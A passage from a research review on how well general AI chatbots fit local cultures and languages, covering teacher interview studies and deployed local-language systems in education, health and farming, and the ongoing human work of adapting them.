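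Training on authentic local material does not guarantee an improvement either. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on Arabic proverbs and poetry had no overall effect on how well models answered questions about Arab culture. The models corrected some earlier mistakes but got other questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) compared Arabic, Chinese and Japanese training data and found that the features associated with good results differed by language and by model, so developers can't assume that data chosen for one language or model will suit another.

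Many published gains also depend on automatic scoring. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities assessed AI-generated stories with pictures. They considered whether names, food, clothing and behaviour were present and whether they suited the story. Language models scored the same stories, and their scores matched the representatives' assessments more closely for some communities than for others. A developer who relies on such scores could report an improvement that local readers would not notice.

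### Web search

Search could supply missing facts without further training. Chen and colleagues tested this on MSQA by giving several models results from the same search system before they answered. GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite, a Chinese model, gained four to five percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%.

The researchers give two reasons. Facts known mainly to local people often appear on sites that search engines index poorly, so the search may not find them. Even when it finds the right page, the model may fail to connect the page's content with the question. Searching in English would rarely help, since an audit found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages.

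A newer model can improve accuracy more than search does. Without searching, GPT-5.2 answered 44.5% of the questions fully correctly, and its successor GPT-5.5 answered 55.1%. The search experiment did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on the benchmark at 67.9%, because the researchers could not connect it to their system. It is also hard for a product to search only when the model is unsure, because most of the models were right just 20–50% of the time on questions where they reported more than 90% confidence.

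MSQA is a limited test of search because it covers no Hindi, Arabic or Swahili, and the answers to its questions do not change. It therefore could not measure the advantage search has over further training when a government revises a curriculum or a subsidy, since the new page becomes available without any work on the model.

Other tests also showed modest benefits. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026) describes a system that retrieved regional information to answer BLEnD questions. The system did better in some languages, but Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese still lagged. On *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), which asks about videos from different cultures, search raised GPT-5's score from 42.2 to 44.8. A model has to recognise a ritual or dish on screen before it can look it up.

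A model can also retrieve from a prepared collection of documents, an approach that *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) compares with searching the open web. A prepared collection avoids the problem of poorly indexed sites, but a local expert has to choose or write the documents and replace them when they go out of date.

### Safety training in English

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid offensive replies, and they do much of this work in English. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews evidence that the protection carries over poorly to languages with little digital text, such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Similarly, when researchers corrected a model's factual error in English, the correction often failed to appear in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A school that uses a chatbot in Kannada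 therefore cannot rely on safety tests that the developer ran in English.

Standard tests for toxic language can miss culturally harmful replies, because a reply can show contempt for a local custom without using abusive words. In one experiment that Banerjee and colleagues review, people from 11 cultures judged replies on subjects such as religion, migration and politics, and researchers trained models on their preferences. Culturally harmful replies became much less common, and the models' answers were at least as useful as before.

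## What must teachers do to make a general chatbot fit their classrooms?

When a developer adapts a model badly or not at all, its users have to do the remaining work. A teacher who gets an unsuitable worksheet from ChatGPT can reword the request, correct the worksheet by hand or write a new one themselves. Xiao and colleagues asked 30 teachers about this work, ten each in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. They call the gap between a chatbot's default output and what a classroom needs "cultural distance", and judge its size by how much a teacher has to do to close it.

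### Judging distance by effort

The term "cultural distance" comes from research on international business, where it is an index of how much two countries' values differ. Xiao and colleagues borrow only the idea that distance comes in degrees. In their study, distance depends on the task, so a teacher can find the same chatbot close to what she needs for one task and far from it for another. One South African science teacher described five of the study's six forms of distance.

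The level of distance depends on how much effort the teacher made and whether it worked. Distance is low when a few changes of wording are enough. It is medium when the teacher has to prompt repeatedly, rewrite the output or switch to a specialised tool, but gets a usable result. It is high when several attempts fail, or when a rule blocks the request and there is nothing to try. The researchers did not count slow responses, awkward interfaces or invented facts unrelated to the local setting.

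The table shows how many of the ten teachers in each place described each form.

| Level | What the teacher wanted | South Africa | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Messages to parents and pupils | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Low | Engaging class activities | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Mid | Test questions at the right level | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Mid | Activities that draw on pupils' cultures | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| High | Help with a local language or tradition | 7 | 1 | 0 |
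| High | Something that a company or school rule blocked | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Light edits

A special education teacher in Taiwan did not know how to tell a parent that an autistic child would be changing schools. ChatGPT suggested first taking the child to walk around and play at the new school a few times. She followed the advice and reported that the child accepted the move calmly.

Class activities were just as easy to come up with. The South African science teacher wanted to introduce force and work, and she got the idea from an educational tool called Mindjoy to have pupils push a tree as hard as they could, which they enjoyed. The tree doesn't move, so the pupils did no work in the physics sense.

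Xiao and colleagues argue that these tasks are easy because the training data contain plenty of tactful messages and lively lessons, so the model's norms already match the teacher's. That is plausible, but the tree lesson may work because it needs almost no local knowledge, and interviews cannot show which explanation is right.

### Repeated prompting and rewriting

ChatGPT often wrote test questions at the wrong level. An American high school teacher found that its questions mostly tested recall of facts, and he had to add words such as "college-level" to get harder ones. Another American, who teaches special education, got equations to solve for *x* when she wanted questions for third graders. A South African teacher pasted passages from the textbook into his prompts. A teacher in Taiwan wrote the details herself and used ChatGPT only for formatting.

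Some teachers switched to tools made for schools, such as MagicSchool, and needed fewer attempts. But *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026), which presents a chatbot for teacher education, reviews studies of MagicSchool and reports that teachers still had to write specific prompts, check the results and fit them to their context.

Teachers often had to supply the cultural content themselves for activities that drew on pupils' cultures. A South African English teacher who wanted to connect Shakespeare with her pupils' lives found the AI's suggestions vague. She kept the general idea and added a comparison with Zulu marriage, whose ties she said are hard to break. An American teacher mentioned the organisation Girls Who Code in her prompts so that ChatGPT would include women in examples about technology. She also struggled to get images of children of colour, so a chatbot can fit some American classrooms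 poorly too.

### Gaps that effort did not close

A South African teacher of English and Sepedi, one of the country's official languages, wanted to explain ideas in Sepedi, which most of his pupils speak at home. ChatGPT's Sepedi made no sense to him, and it sometimes answered in Sesotho, a related language. After several attempts, he went back to English. Another teacher wrote in Afrikaans to Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp. It began to answer, then deleted the text and replied that it could not help.

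A kindergarten teacher in Taiwan was preparing material on Indigenous food. Some groups marinate raw meat with millet, and the village she described has its own version with a shorter marinade and a different name. ChatGPT could not tell the two dishes apart. When the researchers searched for the names, they found almost nothing online. The teacher is not a member of the Indigenous community and usually asks the village elders.

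The two blocked cases are very different. ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, refused to answer some questions about Taiwan that a primary school teacher there asked for a lesson. A school in Texas banned all use of AI by teachers. It gave no official reason, but a humanities teacher connected the ban with local campaigns to remove books. Xiao and colleagues count both cases as cultural distance because both reflect ideas about what belongs in a classroom. The Texas case fits that concept less well, since the school would have banned the chatbot however well its answers suited the pupils.

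The gaps classed as "high" distance also differ greatly in how long they are likely to last. Meta AI began an answer in Afrikaans and then withdrew it, so the obstacle may have been a product decision that the company could reverse. ChatGPT's Sepedi may have improved since the interviews, as newer models have on some tasks in African languages. Chatbots will lack information about the millet dish until someone records it.

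Xiao and colleagues say three warning signs of high distance are visible before a teacher tries: a language with little digital text, knowledge that nobody has put online, and a topic that a product blocks. Without such signs, "high distance" would mean only that a teacher had tried and failed, and it would not explain why. Xiao and colleagues concede that they still sorted borderline cases partly by outcome.

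### What the 30 interviews can support

The researchers aimed to develop a concept, so the counts in the table are not estimates of how common each problem is. They recruited only teachers who used chatbots often and had some interest or experience in cultural adaptation. Such teachers keep trying longer than most, so the study probably understates how often ordinary users give up. Their interest in culture could also make them quicker to notice cultural problems. The researchers relied on what the teachers remembered and chose to tell them, and did not observe lessons or use chat records.

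Even so, it is hard to dismiss that seven of the ten South Africans in the table described a failure with a local language or tradition, while none of the Americans did. Unsuitable test questions, by comparison, came up about equally often in all three places.

### Work that nobody records

According to Xiao and colleagues, teachers improvise many of these corrections each time. Neither the developer nor the teacher in the next school ever sees the comparison with Zulu marriage. In this sense, teachers already do continuing adaptation, but alone and without leaving a record that could improve the system. The researchers suggest settings for grade, curriculum, language and community that persist between sessions. For questions about undigitised knowledge, they want the chatbot to mark its answer as uncertain and tell the teacher to consult a local expert.

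*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) describes similar work in Punjab, Pakistan, based on interviews with 13 teachers, four administrators and one student between March and October 2026. One government-school teacher asked AI for a twelve-question test, but only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI but checked every test against the book.

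Nine of the 13 teachers accepted AI drafts or more substantial help with lesson plans, but none let AI draft the learning objectives. Farooq and colleagues attribute this difference to whether teachers have a standard to check the AI's work against. Teachers can compare an activity with a syllabus or a mark with a rubric, but they use the objectives themselves to judge the rest of the lesson.

Teachers also need to know a topic to check what a chatbot says about it, so those who most need its help are the least able to catch its mistakes. One experienced science teacher in Punjab tried twice to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI support. Both lessons failed, and the teacher succeeded only after going back to the textbook.

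Teachers in Hawai'i face the same problem with culture. Besides its survey, *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* reports interviews with four educators from public schools with Hawaiian-language programmes. One said that ChatGPT portrayed colonisation in a positive light. Another had to push it to use Hawaiian terms and got stock phrases about a "lush tropical paradise". A third got better results by asking for an Indigenous Hawaiian perspective, but thought it strange to have to specify this when requesting a lesson in Hawaiian.

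These teachers noticed the faults because they knew enough to look for them. A colleague from elsewhere might not, and would have few places to check, because much of the knowledge is passed on orally. One teacher learns his town's stories from his wife, who grew up there, while others ask elders. If teachers take every doubtful answer to the same few people, the chatbot saves the teachers time but adds to the work of the people they ask. Building lessons without a chatbot is also slow, however. One teacher said that a set of Hawaiian-based lessons had taken about six weeks to build with colleagues. Even a draft that needs heavy correction could therefore be worth having, though none of these studies timed the corrections.

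Support for checking is also uneven. In Punjab, private-school teachers described lesson-planning software, training and, in one case, a monthly award for using AI. Most government-school teachers checked alone. One of them taught classes of 50 to 70 and lost about a month of lessons to duties such as polio campaigns and elections. The province had issued no guidance on teachers' use of AI. In Karnataka, by contrast, reviewers check Shiksha Copilot's lesson plans before teachers customise them.

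Some of the Punjab teachers' objections were not about the quality of the output. Eleven of the 13 did not use AI to encourage or emotionally support pupils, a task close to the one that went smoothly in Taiwan. Several in government schools refused to let AI mark quizzes, even with an answer key, because they expected pupils to look for signs of the teacher's own effort. A scale that measures how much work it takes to fix an output cannot capture this kind of refusal. A better model would not resolve the objection, which may be the most cultural one because it concerns what a teacher owes a pupil.

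### Which complaints are about culture?

A rough way to sort the complaints is to ask whether the same teacher would still have them in an American school. A teacher who gets algebra for eight-year-olds could have the same problem there, as the American example shows, but the Sepedi teacher's complaint would disappear. The complaint about the Punjab textbook falls in between, because a chatbot can stray from any syllabus but was probably trained on more material about American ones.

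In *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026) measured some of these problems separately. They asked four models science and mathematics questions from Nepal's approved textbooks for grades 5 to 10. People who knew the curriculum marked each answer pass or fail on seven measures. Clarity required language that suited the grade and avoided jargon, and local relevance required examples Nepali pupils could relate to. The table gives the percentage of answers that failed on three of the measures.

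| Model | Unclear for the grade | Not locally relevant | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.4% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.9% | 9.7% | 2.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 22.5% | 19.9% | 4.9% |

The two American models explained poorly more often than they used foreign examples, about four times as often for GPT-4o and twice as often for Claude. The two Chinese models had both problems about equally often. Kimi K2 did worst with the youngest pupils, and 39% of its answers in grade 5 mathematics failed on local relevance. Acharya and colleagues conclude that a model from one part of Asia does not automatically suit another part.

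These figures probably overstate the models' performance. Some questions already contained local details, such as a loan in Nepali rupees or plants from the Terai, the country's southern plains, and a model could reuse them. The study covers science and mathematics, where culture matters less than in history, and leaves testing in Nepali to future work. Acharya and colleagues do not report how many questions they asked. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may explain things better.

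In Cameroon, most of the complaints were about access. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (Cannanure, Yinkfu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-week training course in September 2025 in which primary school teachers used a WhatsApp chatbot for about half an hour a day. Charity staff had prepared the lessons, some with a language model's help. The chatbot delivered them through fixed menus and, unlike ChatGPT, could not answer open questions.

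The 47 teachers who completed the final survey gave the chatbot an average usability score of 7.82, against 7.33 for an online form, a difference that was barely statistically significant. They found the two about equally easy to learn. The comparison is weak because the form was a questionnaire that everyone filled in first, while the chatbot taught a course and came with guided practice. Two members of the research team also have ties to the company that helped deploy the chatbot.

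The interviews and group discussions are more informative. Teachers complained about weak networks, the cost of data and menus that kept returning them to the same place. The lessons were only in English, although about 40% of the teachers were more comfortable in French. Unlike Sepedi, French is a language that models write well, so the project could have fixed this by translating the lessons.

One teacher's complaint was plainly cultural, and it concerned AI tools in general. She had looked up "inclusive education" expecting material on children with disabilities, but the answer concentrated on issues such as transgender inclusion, which to her "felt like it was imposing another culture". The distance might be low on Xiao and colleagues' scale, since adding "children with disabilities" to the question would probably have produced what she wanted. A teacher can therefore feel strongly that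 a tool comes from somewhere else even when little editing is needed.

Many teachers don't use AI at all. According to *Launch of TALIS 2024 South Africa Report*, a speech by government minister Gwarube on an international survey of teachers, nearly half of South African teachers use it. Among those who don't, 75% cite inadequate infrastructure and 57% a lack of skills. The averages across the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, are 37% for infrastructure and 75% for skills.

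Interviews with Nigerian teachers support the same conclusion. Adejoro, Anuyah and colleagues, in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Perspectives on AI Education*, showed pupils' essays about AI to six Nigerian and six American teachers. All six Americans used AI or other technology in class, compared with two of the Nigerians, although the Nigerians came from relatively well-resourced city schools. An Igbo teacher described working with a lesson plan and chalk. Another Nigerian teacher did have a cultural complaint, but it was that pupils had to write longer, more specific Google searches to find anything about their own area.

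A chatbot should be compared with what teachers would otherwise use. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) analysed 40,350 messages that 469 teachers in Sierra Leone sent to a WhatsApp chatbot over 17 months. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with instructions to use simple English and assume that classrooms had few resources. When the researchers entered a sample of the same questions into the local version of Google, only about 2% of the results came from Sierra Leonean websites and 86% from American ones.

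Loading one search result used about 3,100 times as much data as an AI reply. By 2024, a thousand AI replies cost $0.30, including computing, while the data for a thousand search results cost $2.41. In a blind comparison, 25 teachers rated the AI's answers 1.23 points higher for relevance than the search results on a five-point scale. They found inaccurate information in 10% of the AI's answers and 31% of the search results.

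So an old American model with one set of instructions did better than the web, at least for the basic factual questions that made up most of the messages. But Björkegren and colleagues recruited those 25 teachers from around the world, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well the answers suited a classroom in Sierra Leone. Use also fell from 70% of the teachers in their first month to roughly 25% by the seventeenth, and the data do not show whether poor fit was one of the reasons.

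## What does continuing local work consist of in deployed systems?

Teachers who fix a chatbot's output on their own leave no record for others, but in some projects people collect such corrections and build them into the system. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied eight systems that work this way, in education, health care, farming and law, and asked the people behind them what the work involved. Much of it recurs because a ministry revises a textbook, a state introduces a new benefit, farmers in another district have their own word for fever, or a company releases a better speech model.

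### Eight systems in seven countries

The table shows the size of each system at the time of the study. ReadAI and LegalTranslateAI are pseudonyms.

| System | What it does | Scale | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiksha Copilot | Drafts lesson plans | 1,100 teachers | India |
| ReadAI | Assesses children's reading aloud | 5,000 children | India, Colombia |
| ASHABot | Answers community health workers' questions | 5,000 health workers | India |
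| CataractBot | Answers eye surgery patients' questions | 2,000 patients | India |
| PROMPTS | Answers text messages from pregnant women and new mothers | 350,000 women | Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria |
| FarmerChat | Gives farming advice | 15,000 farmers | India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria |
| VetBot | Gives advice on sick livestock | Under 500 users | India |
| LegalTranslateAI | Drafts translations of court judgments | 120,000 judgments | India, Bangladesh |

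The systems support 18 languages between them. In June and July 2025, the researchers interviewed ten developers and seven domain experts. They read each project's papers and documentation, and sent each project's team a summary to correct.

The researchers chose only free services, run by non-profits, that already had active users. The sample includes no closed projects and no comparison group of projects that adapted a model once and then left it alone. So the study can describe continuing work and explain why people do it, but it cannot show that systems with more of this work do better. Its informants build and run the systems, so they are likely to think their own work is necessary. The researchers did not interview any farmers, mothers or pupils. Seven of the eight systems operate in India.

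The study is not fully independent either. Two of its four authors helped develop CataractBot, ASHABot and Shiksha Copilot, though neither took part in the interviews. Microsoft Research's *Advancing AI to meet needs of the global majority* (2025) lists one of the four, Tanuja Ganu, among the researchers on a project to improve FarmerChat. Microsoft Research has also worked with Jacaranda Health, the Kenyan non-profit that runs PROMPTS, on sorting mothers' messages. Still, many of the most informative passages describe problems that people with a stake in a project have little reason to invent.

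### Rules and curricula change

Shiksha Copilot bases its lesson plans on each state's prescribed textbooks and uses the language model's general knowledge only for extra activities. The drafts still contain mistakes. A group of teachers therefore corrects the language, checks the teaching quality and compares each plan with the curriculum before classroom teachers see it. There are about 800 plans for each of six grades:

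800 × 6 = 4,800 plans per state

If each check took 20 minutes (an assumed figure), the total would be 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work for one person. In an earlier version of their study, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues say the team must repeat the whole review whenever a state revises its curriculum. That may happen every year or less often, so the team cannot easily plan for it. When the project enters a new state, people must create and check the plans from scratch. One domain expert on the project saw this recurring work as a serious threat to the project's future.

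Some requirements have little to do with what children learn. Teachers hand their lesson plans to supervisors as official records, and Telangana requires a different format from neighbouring Karnataka. The same expert said that teachers would not consider a plan in the wrong format, however good its content.

ASHABot had a similar problem with a new government policy. Patients often ask community health workers which benefits they can claim, and the workers pass the questions on to the chatbot, which answers from documents that experts have collected. When the state of Rajasthan introduced the LADO scheme, which pays families that have a baby girl, ASHABot could not answer questions about it because none of its documents mentioned it. The experts spotted the gap from users' feedback and the conversation logs they receive by email every day, and added the information.

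ASHABot uses retrieval, so the team only had to add a document to make this repair. Most of the work was noticing the gap. A general chatbot with web search might also have found the scheme if the state had described it on a page that search engines index well.

FarmerChat's advice has to follow the local agriculture department's guidelines, which differ by region. The government of Andhra Pradesh, for example, promotes natural farming and does not want advice that encourages chemical use. For farmers there, FarmerChat searches only that government's documents and not FarmerChat's general collection. Adapting the system to a region therefore means adapting it to official policy, which individual farmers may not agree with.

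### Failures that appear only in use

ReadAI checks a child's reading aloud against the printed text. Ordinary speech recognition can hide reading mistakes because it favours the words a speaker probably meant. If a child read "the cat sit on the mat", it might transcribe "sit" as "sat". It also performs poorly with children because developers design it for adult speech. ReadAI's parent organisation therefore built its own model, which relies more on the sound and less on which words usually go together.

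This took a great deal of local help. Field staff and partner organisations collected about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children, an average of 50 seconds per child. Besides the project's trained annotators, 2,900 volunteers spent a total of 475 hours labelling 33,000 samples.

The team first recorded children with noise-cancelling microphones to get clean data. But children take the tests in noisy places, where the model did badly, so the team had to collect its data again. A trial in a few ordinary schools might have revealed the problem before the team recorded so much. The case is therefore better evidence for testing early and on a small scale than for a permanent local team. FarmerChat's developers, by contrast, recorded farmers in the fields, where they would be using the app.

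VetBot's mistake was harder to foresee. When a farmer asked in Tamil about treating lambs, the system would retrieve treatments for goats. The study gives the Tamil word for goat as *aadu* and the term for lamb as *semmari aadu*, which contains the word for goat. The answer could look sensible to anyone who did not read Tamil or had not seen the question, but the project's livestock experts caught the error.

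To avoid such confusions, several projects keep their documents in English, where retrieval works better, and translate users' questions. They then have to translate local material into English too. Digital Green, FarmerChat's parent organisation, has been gathering farming videos since 2008, including thousands made by farmers. According to Microsoft Research, the library now has more than 10,000 videos in over 40 languages and dialects. Software translates the transcripts, but people still have to do substantial checking.

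ASHABot's team assumed that health workers would need no training because they already used WhatsApp. Some workers found the chatbot difficult to use, and the project now trains workers when it enters a new district.

*How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) reports that a small group of mothers using PROMPTS each sent more than 100 questions in six months. The conversation logs showed that they were resending the same questions because replies were slow, though usage counts alone would have made them look like enthusiastic users. The model could not answer those questions confidently and had passed them to the human helpdesk. In response, Jacaranda Health trained the model on more topics, and response times fell.

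Some failures of this kind don't involve culture. In Ghana, PROMPTS's response time rose from under 2 seconds to as much as 45 seconds over one month, while the usual monitoring showed nothing offline. About 5% of the 27,000 Ghanaian mothers on the service had no recorded pregnancy status, and the software kept trying to process their incomplete records. An engineer anywhere could have fixed that fault, so a budget for "continuing local work" can include a good deal of ordinary software maintenance.

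### New users bring new words

VetBot's field staff reported that farmers in Tamil Nadu used dialect words the system did not recognise, including several for "fever". The developers added the words to the prompt. As more words came in, the prompt became unmanageable, and the team instead asked farmers to adapt to the system by using "standard Tamil".

FarmerChat had more success with Bhojpuri, a language spoken in the Indian state of Bihar. Language models handle Bhojpuri much worse than Hindi, so the team and local people drew up a glossary of words that Bhojpuri-speaking farmers commonly use in place of certain Hindi ones. The software replaces these words with their Hindi equivalents before the model processes the question. This was much easier than training a Bhojpuri model.

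The two cases suggest that a glossary works better than a prompt for a growing vocabulary. A glossary can hold thousands of entries because the software looks up only the words in the question, whereas a prompt sends the whole list to the model every time and relies on the model to apply it correctly. But FarmerChat also had more money and staff than VetBot, and the study reports no accuracy figures for either method, so the glossary may not account for all of the difference between them.

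New words come from different groups of users as well as from new places. Women who use FarmerChat often describe farm machinery in everyday language, while men use more technical terms. Older farmers tend to use traditional names for crops and practices. Microsoft Research quotes Ganu as saying that farming terms sometimes change from one district to the next.

One of FarmerChat's domain experts thought it "almost impossible" for a large service to cover every local expression, at least for now. The projects therefore choose a level of detail they can manage, such as Shiksha Copilot's three regions of Karnataka. ReadAI could not record children everywhere in Uttar Pradesh, so its team chose ten districts that together covered as much variety as possible, using an index of how many mother tongues people speak in each area.

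Supporting speech takes further local work. When the researchers did their interviews, language models could produce Kikuyu text for FarmerChat's users in Kenya, but no speech recognition existed for the language, a gap FarmerChat's team could not close in the summer of 2025. By November, Microsoft Research had Kikuyu and Swahili speech models and was refining them with 3,000 hours of recordings from Kenyan partners. The recordings extended its support to six languages: Swahili, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Dholuo, Maa and Somali.

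### New models need new tests

Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a farmer asks a ten-word question about a disease of *masoor* (red lentils). If the software transcribes only *masoor* incorrectly, as "mushroom", the word error rate is 10%. The rate is also 10% if it gets only "please" wrong, although the farmer will probably still get useful advice.

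FarmerChat's team therefore uses a second measure, which penalises mistakes in the names of crops, pests and diseases and in units and numbers. Such terms make up about 20% of the vocabulary that farmers use in the app. With the help of domain experts, the developers trained a language model to recognise them. They also prepared accurate transcripts of recordings from their users. Whenever a new speech model comes out, they compare its transcripts of the same recordings with the accurate ones. The models differed substantially, so the team now picks the best one for each language.

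Continuing involvement need not always be expensive. Local people did most of the work once, when they prepared the transcripts, and the team can test every later model against those transcripts at little cost. The transcripts will need additions as pests, crops and users change. None of the other projects tested models as systematically, and most relied on informal judgements of how well a model handled a language.

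A new model can also force a team to rethink how it divides work among the parts of a system. In Shiksha Copilot, GPT-4 writes each lesson plan in English and an Indian model, Sarvam 2B, translates it into Kannada. The developers used both models because GPT-4 produced good plans but did not handle Kannada well, while Sarvam 2B wrote fluent Kannada but produced weaker plans. A model that did both well would make the translation step unnecessary. Several teams build their systems from separate parts so that they can replace one without redoing the rest.

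Teams sometimes reject newer methods because they suit the job less well. LegalTranslateAI's developers started in 2019 with conventional translation software because language models could not yet do the work. They still use it because it gives them tighter control over legal vocabulary. FarmerChat's team tried a cheaper method of further training that kept much of the improvement in answers, but they dropped it because it slowed replies too much.

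### When local experts cannot keep up

Both CataractBot and ASHABot pass questions they cannot answer to people. The arrangement worked well in one and badly in the other.

CataractBot sends a patient's question to the patient's doctor. Doctors review every answer before it goes out, and a badge shows the patient that the answer has been reviewed. Replies can be slow, but patients expect doctors to be busy, and questions about an eye operation can often wait. The doctors had already been answering patients in WhatsApp groups, so the chatbot made an existing task easier.

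ASHABot forwards questions to several local experts over WhatsApp. The experts are not trained doctors and may have gaps in their knowledge, so a language model combines their replies into one answer. This reduced individual mistakes, but the experts had other work and were given no extra time to answer questions, so they often replied too late. A health worker with a patient in front of her usually needs an answer at once. By the time the reply came, some workers had looked elsewhere and others had left the patient without guidance.

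Experts can avoid the delay by writing answers in advance. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in India that uses such answers for high-risk questions. Users immediately get an answer written by an expert, but only if the experts anticipated the question.

Even a prompt review may not catch mistakes. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026) examined what happened when clinicians received a model's recommendations while seeing patients. In 118 encounters, the tool led clinicians to remove a risk from their own notes. But assessors judged recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%) to be actively harmful, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final records even though a qualified clinician was present.

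The VetBot project tried to expand through volunteers, without support from a government department or other formal body, and this severely limited how many farmers it reached. In Karnataka, by contrast, the education minister launched Shiksha Copilot, and the partner organisation's existing teacher mentors helped teachers use it.

The most surprising omission was work on bias, since all eight projects had close local involvement and were run by people who cared about cultural fit. The teams worked to make answers accurate and to prevent openly dangerous ones. But according to Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, subtler harms, including cultural, caste and identity-based bias, "received no attention" because the teams lacked time and resources.

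In a set of arithmetic problems, every landowner might have a high-caste surname and every labourer a low-caste one. If the sums and format were correct and the names were Indian, a teacher with hundreds of plans to check against the curriculum could approve each problem without noticing the pattern. To find it, someone would have to look for caste bias across many plans, and none of the projects had assigned anyone to do so.

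### Would better general models end the work?

General models may improve fast enough to make local work unnecessary. Something like this happened to PROMPTS.

The service began by accident, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). A network of Kenyan clinics texted pregnant women appointment reminders, and the women replied with questions, such as whether avocados were safe to eat. At first they sent fewer than 100 questions a day, which nurses answered one by one, but they now send about 15,000 a day.

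As the service grew, Jacaranda Health could not find a model that handled African languages such as Hausa and Xhosa even at a basic level. It trained open models further on local text and examples of good answers, and field partners labelled the data. Jacaranda's Swahili model, UlizaLlama, was built on Meta's open model Llama 3, according to the news outlet Context. A developer told researchers that if he had waited a year for OpenAI's models to become good enough, hundreds of thousands of mothers might have gone without answers.

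Varuvel Dennison and colleagues report that commercial models eventually outperformed the Swahili model. For a language as large as Swahili, the team's training therefore gave only a temporary advantage, though mothers benefited in the meantime. The case supports the researchers' advice to try prompts, glossaries and retrieval before paying to train a model, since the next commercial release may make the training redundant.

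Better commercial models removed the need, or at least the main reason, to teach a model to read and write Swahili well. Several other tasks remained.

The first task was sorting messages. A smaller program estimates how urgent each question is before it reaches any language model. Mothers often mix English with a local language in one message, and ready-made programs consistently failed on such text, so project staff labelled about 100,000 real messages to train their own. Newer general models may handle mixed languages better, so this task could eventually disappear too.

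People also still had to deal with the serious cases. At the time of the study PROMPTS received nearly 12,000 questions a day, and the AI could safely handle around 80% of them. That left the helpdesk with about:

12,000 × 0.2 = 2,400 questions a day

Better Swahili alone would not reduce that number. The helpdesk takes medical and urgent questions because a mistake could be dangerous and because a woman with worrying symptoms may need someone to direct her to care.

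Languages other than Swahili needed more supervision. The Swahili model could reply to mothers directly, but helpdesk staff checked every Hausa answer until the developers had enough feedback to trust the output. The team also had to keep its information current, and one developer spoke of refreshing the models with recent questions every six months or year.

It is less clear whether Jacaranda Health has stopped training its own models. On MIT Solve's *PROMPTS* page, the organisation describes a service that handles more than 15,000 questions a day and runs on a version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, adapted to African languages and settings. The team has apparently moved to a new base model and adapted that one too.

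The evidence on accuracy also conflicts. Khan writes in *Context Eats Models for Breakfast* (2026) that Jacaranda Health's models beat general ones on 3,000 questions drawn from real conversations. Neither Khan nor Varuvel Dennison and colleagues name the commercial models they compared or say when the comparison took place. Both accounts could be true if the tests covered different generations of models, or if one used only Swahili and the other a mixture of Swahili and English.

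A local model can be worth keeping even if it is less accurate. Jacaranda Health presents UlizaLlama as a model that organisations with small budgets can run on their own servers, which keeps sensitive information under their control. Adaptation can also still substantially improve models small enough to run this way. A small model adapted for African languages scored about 15 percentage points higher than its base model on Swahili school questions in Cohere Labs Community's *NILEAGI-SUB* (2026).

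The best evidence that general models need less local help comes from Rwanda. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four districts. Experts rated answers to 524 of them on 11 measures, such as accuracy. None of the five models tested had been trained for Rwanda, but all of them did better than local clinicians on every measure. Gemini-2 and GPT-4o scored highest, averaging 4.49 and 4.48 out of 5, and both are now well behind the best available models. Scores fell by only about 0.15 points on average in Kinyarwanda, the national language.

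These results make it hard to argue that every health chatbot needs its own trained model, but they cover only part of what a chatbot has to do. Much of what a health worker asks about is ordinary medicine, which doctors have described at length online, and the experts judged single written answers. The LADO scheme was a different problem, because a model trained on plenty of text about newborn babies can still lack information about a payment that Rajasthan introduced last month.

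Khan, who works for a philanthropic funder, argues that models are already good enough for health care in poor countries. At the final event of a programme for ten organisations building health services on WhatsApp, no team said it needed a better model. They wanted better instructions, local clinical guidelines and ways to pass patients to a person. This is one observer's impression of a selected group, and the argument is more convincing for Swahili or Hindi than for languages such as Lumasaba, in which current models score very low.

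Software may also take over some of the upkeep. A program could check a state government's website for new schemes and draft an entry for an expert to approve. It would miss a scheme that officials had announced only at a meeting, and it could not detect that a village clinic had run out of a medicine unless someone recorded the shortage.

Some of the remaining work does not depend on how good the model is. In LegalTranslateAI, court translators use the software for a first draft and then do most of the work themselves, because they are responsible for the result. A judge must approve each translation before the court releases it. Even then, it carries a notice that it is for information only and has no legal standing.

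## Does involving local educators and communities produce better results?

Showing that local involvement improves a system requires a comparison, and Varuvel Dennison and colleagues' study of eight projects did not include one. Researchers have compared AI drafts before and after local people corrected them, local people's ratings with those of other judges, and pupils who had an AI tutor with pupils who did not. The most direct test would compare two versions of one system that differ only in how long local people stay involved.

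### What local review changed in Shiksha Copilot

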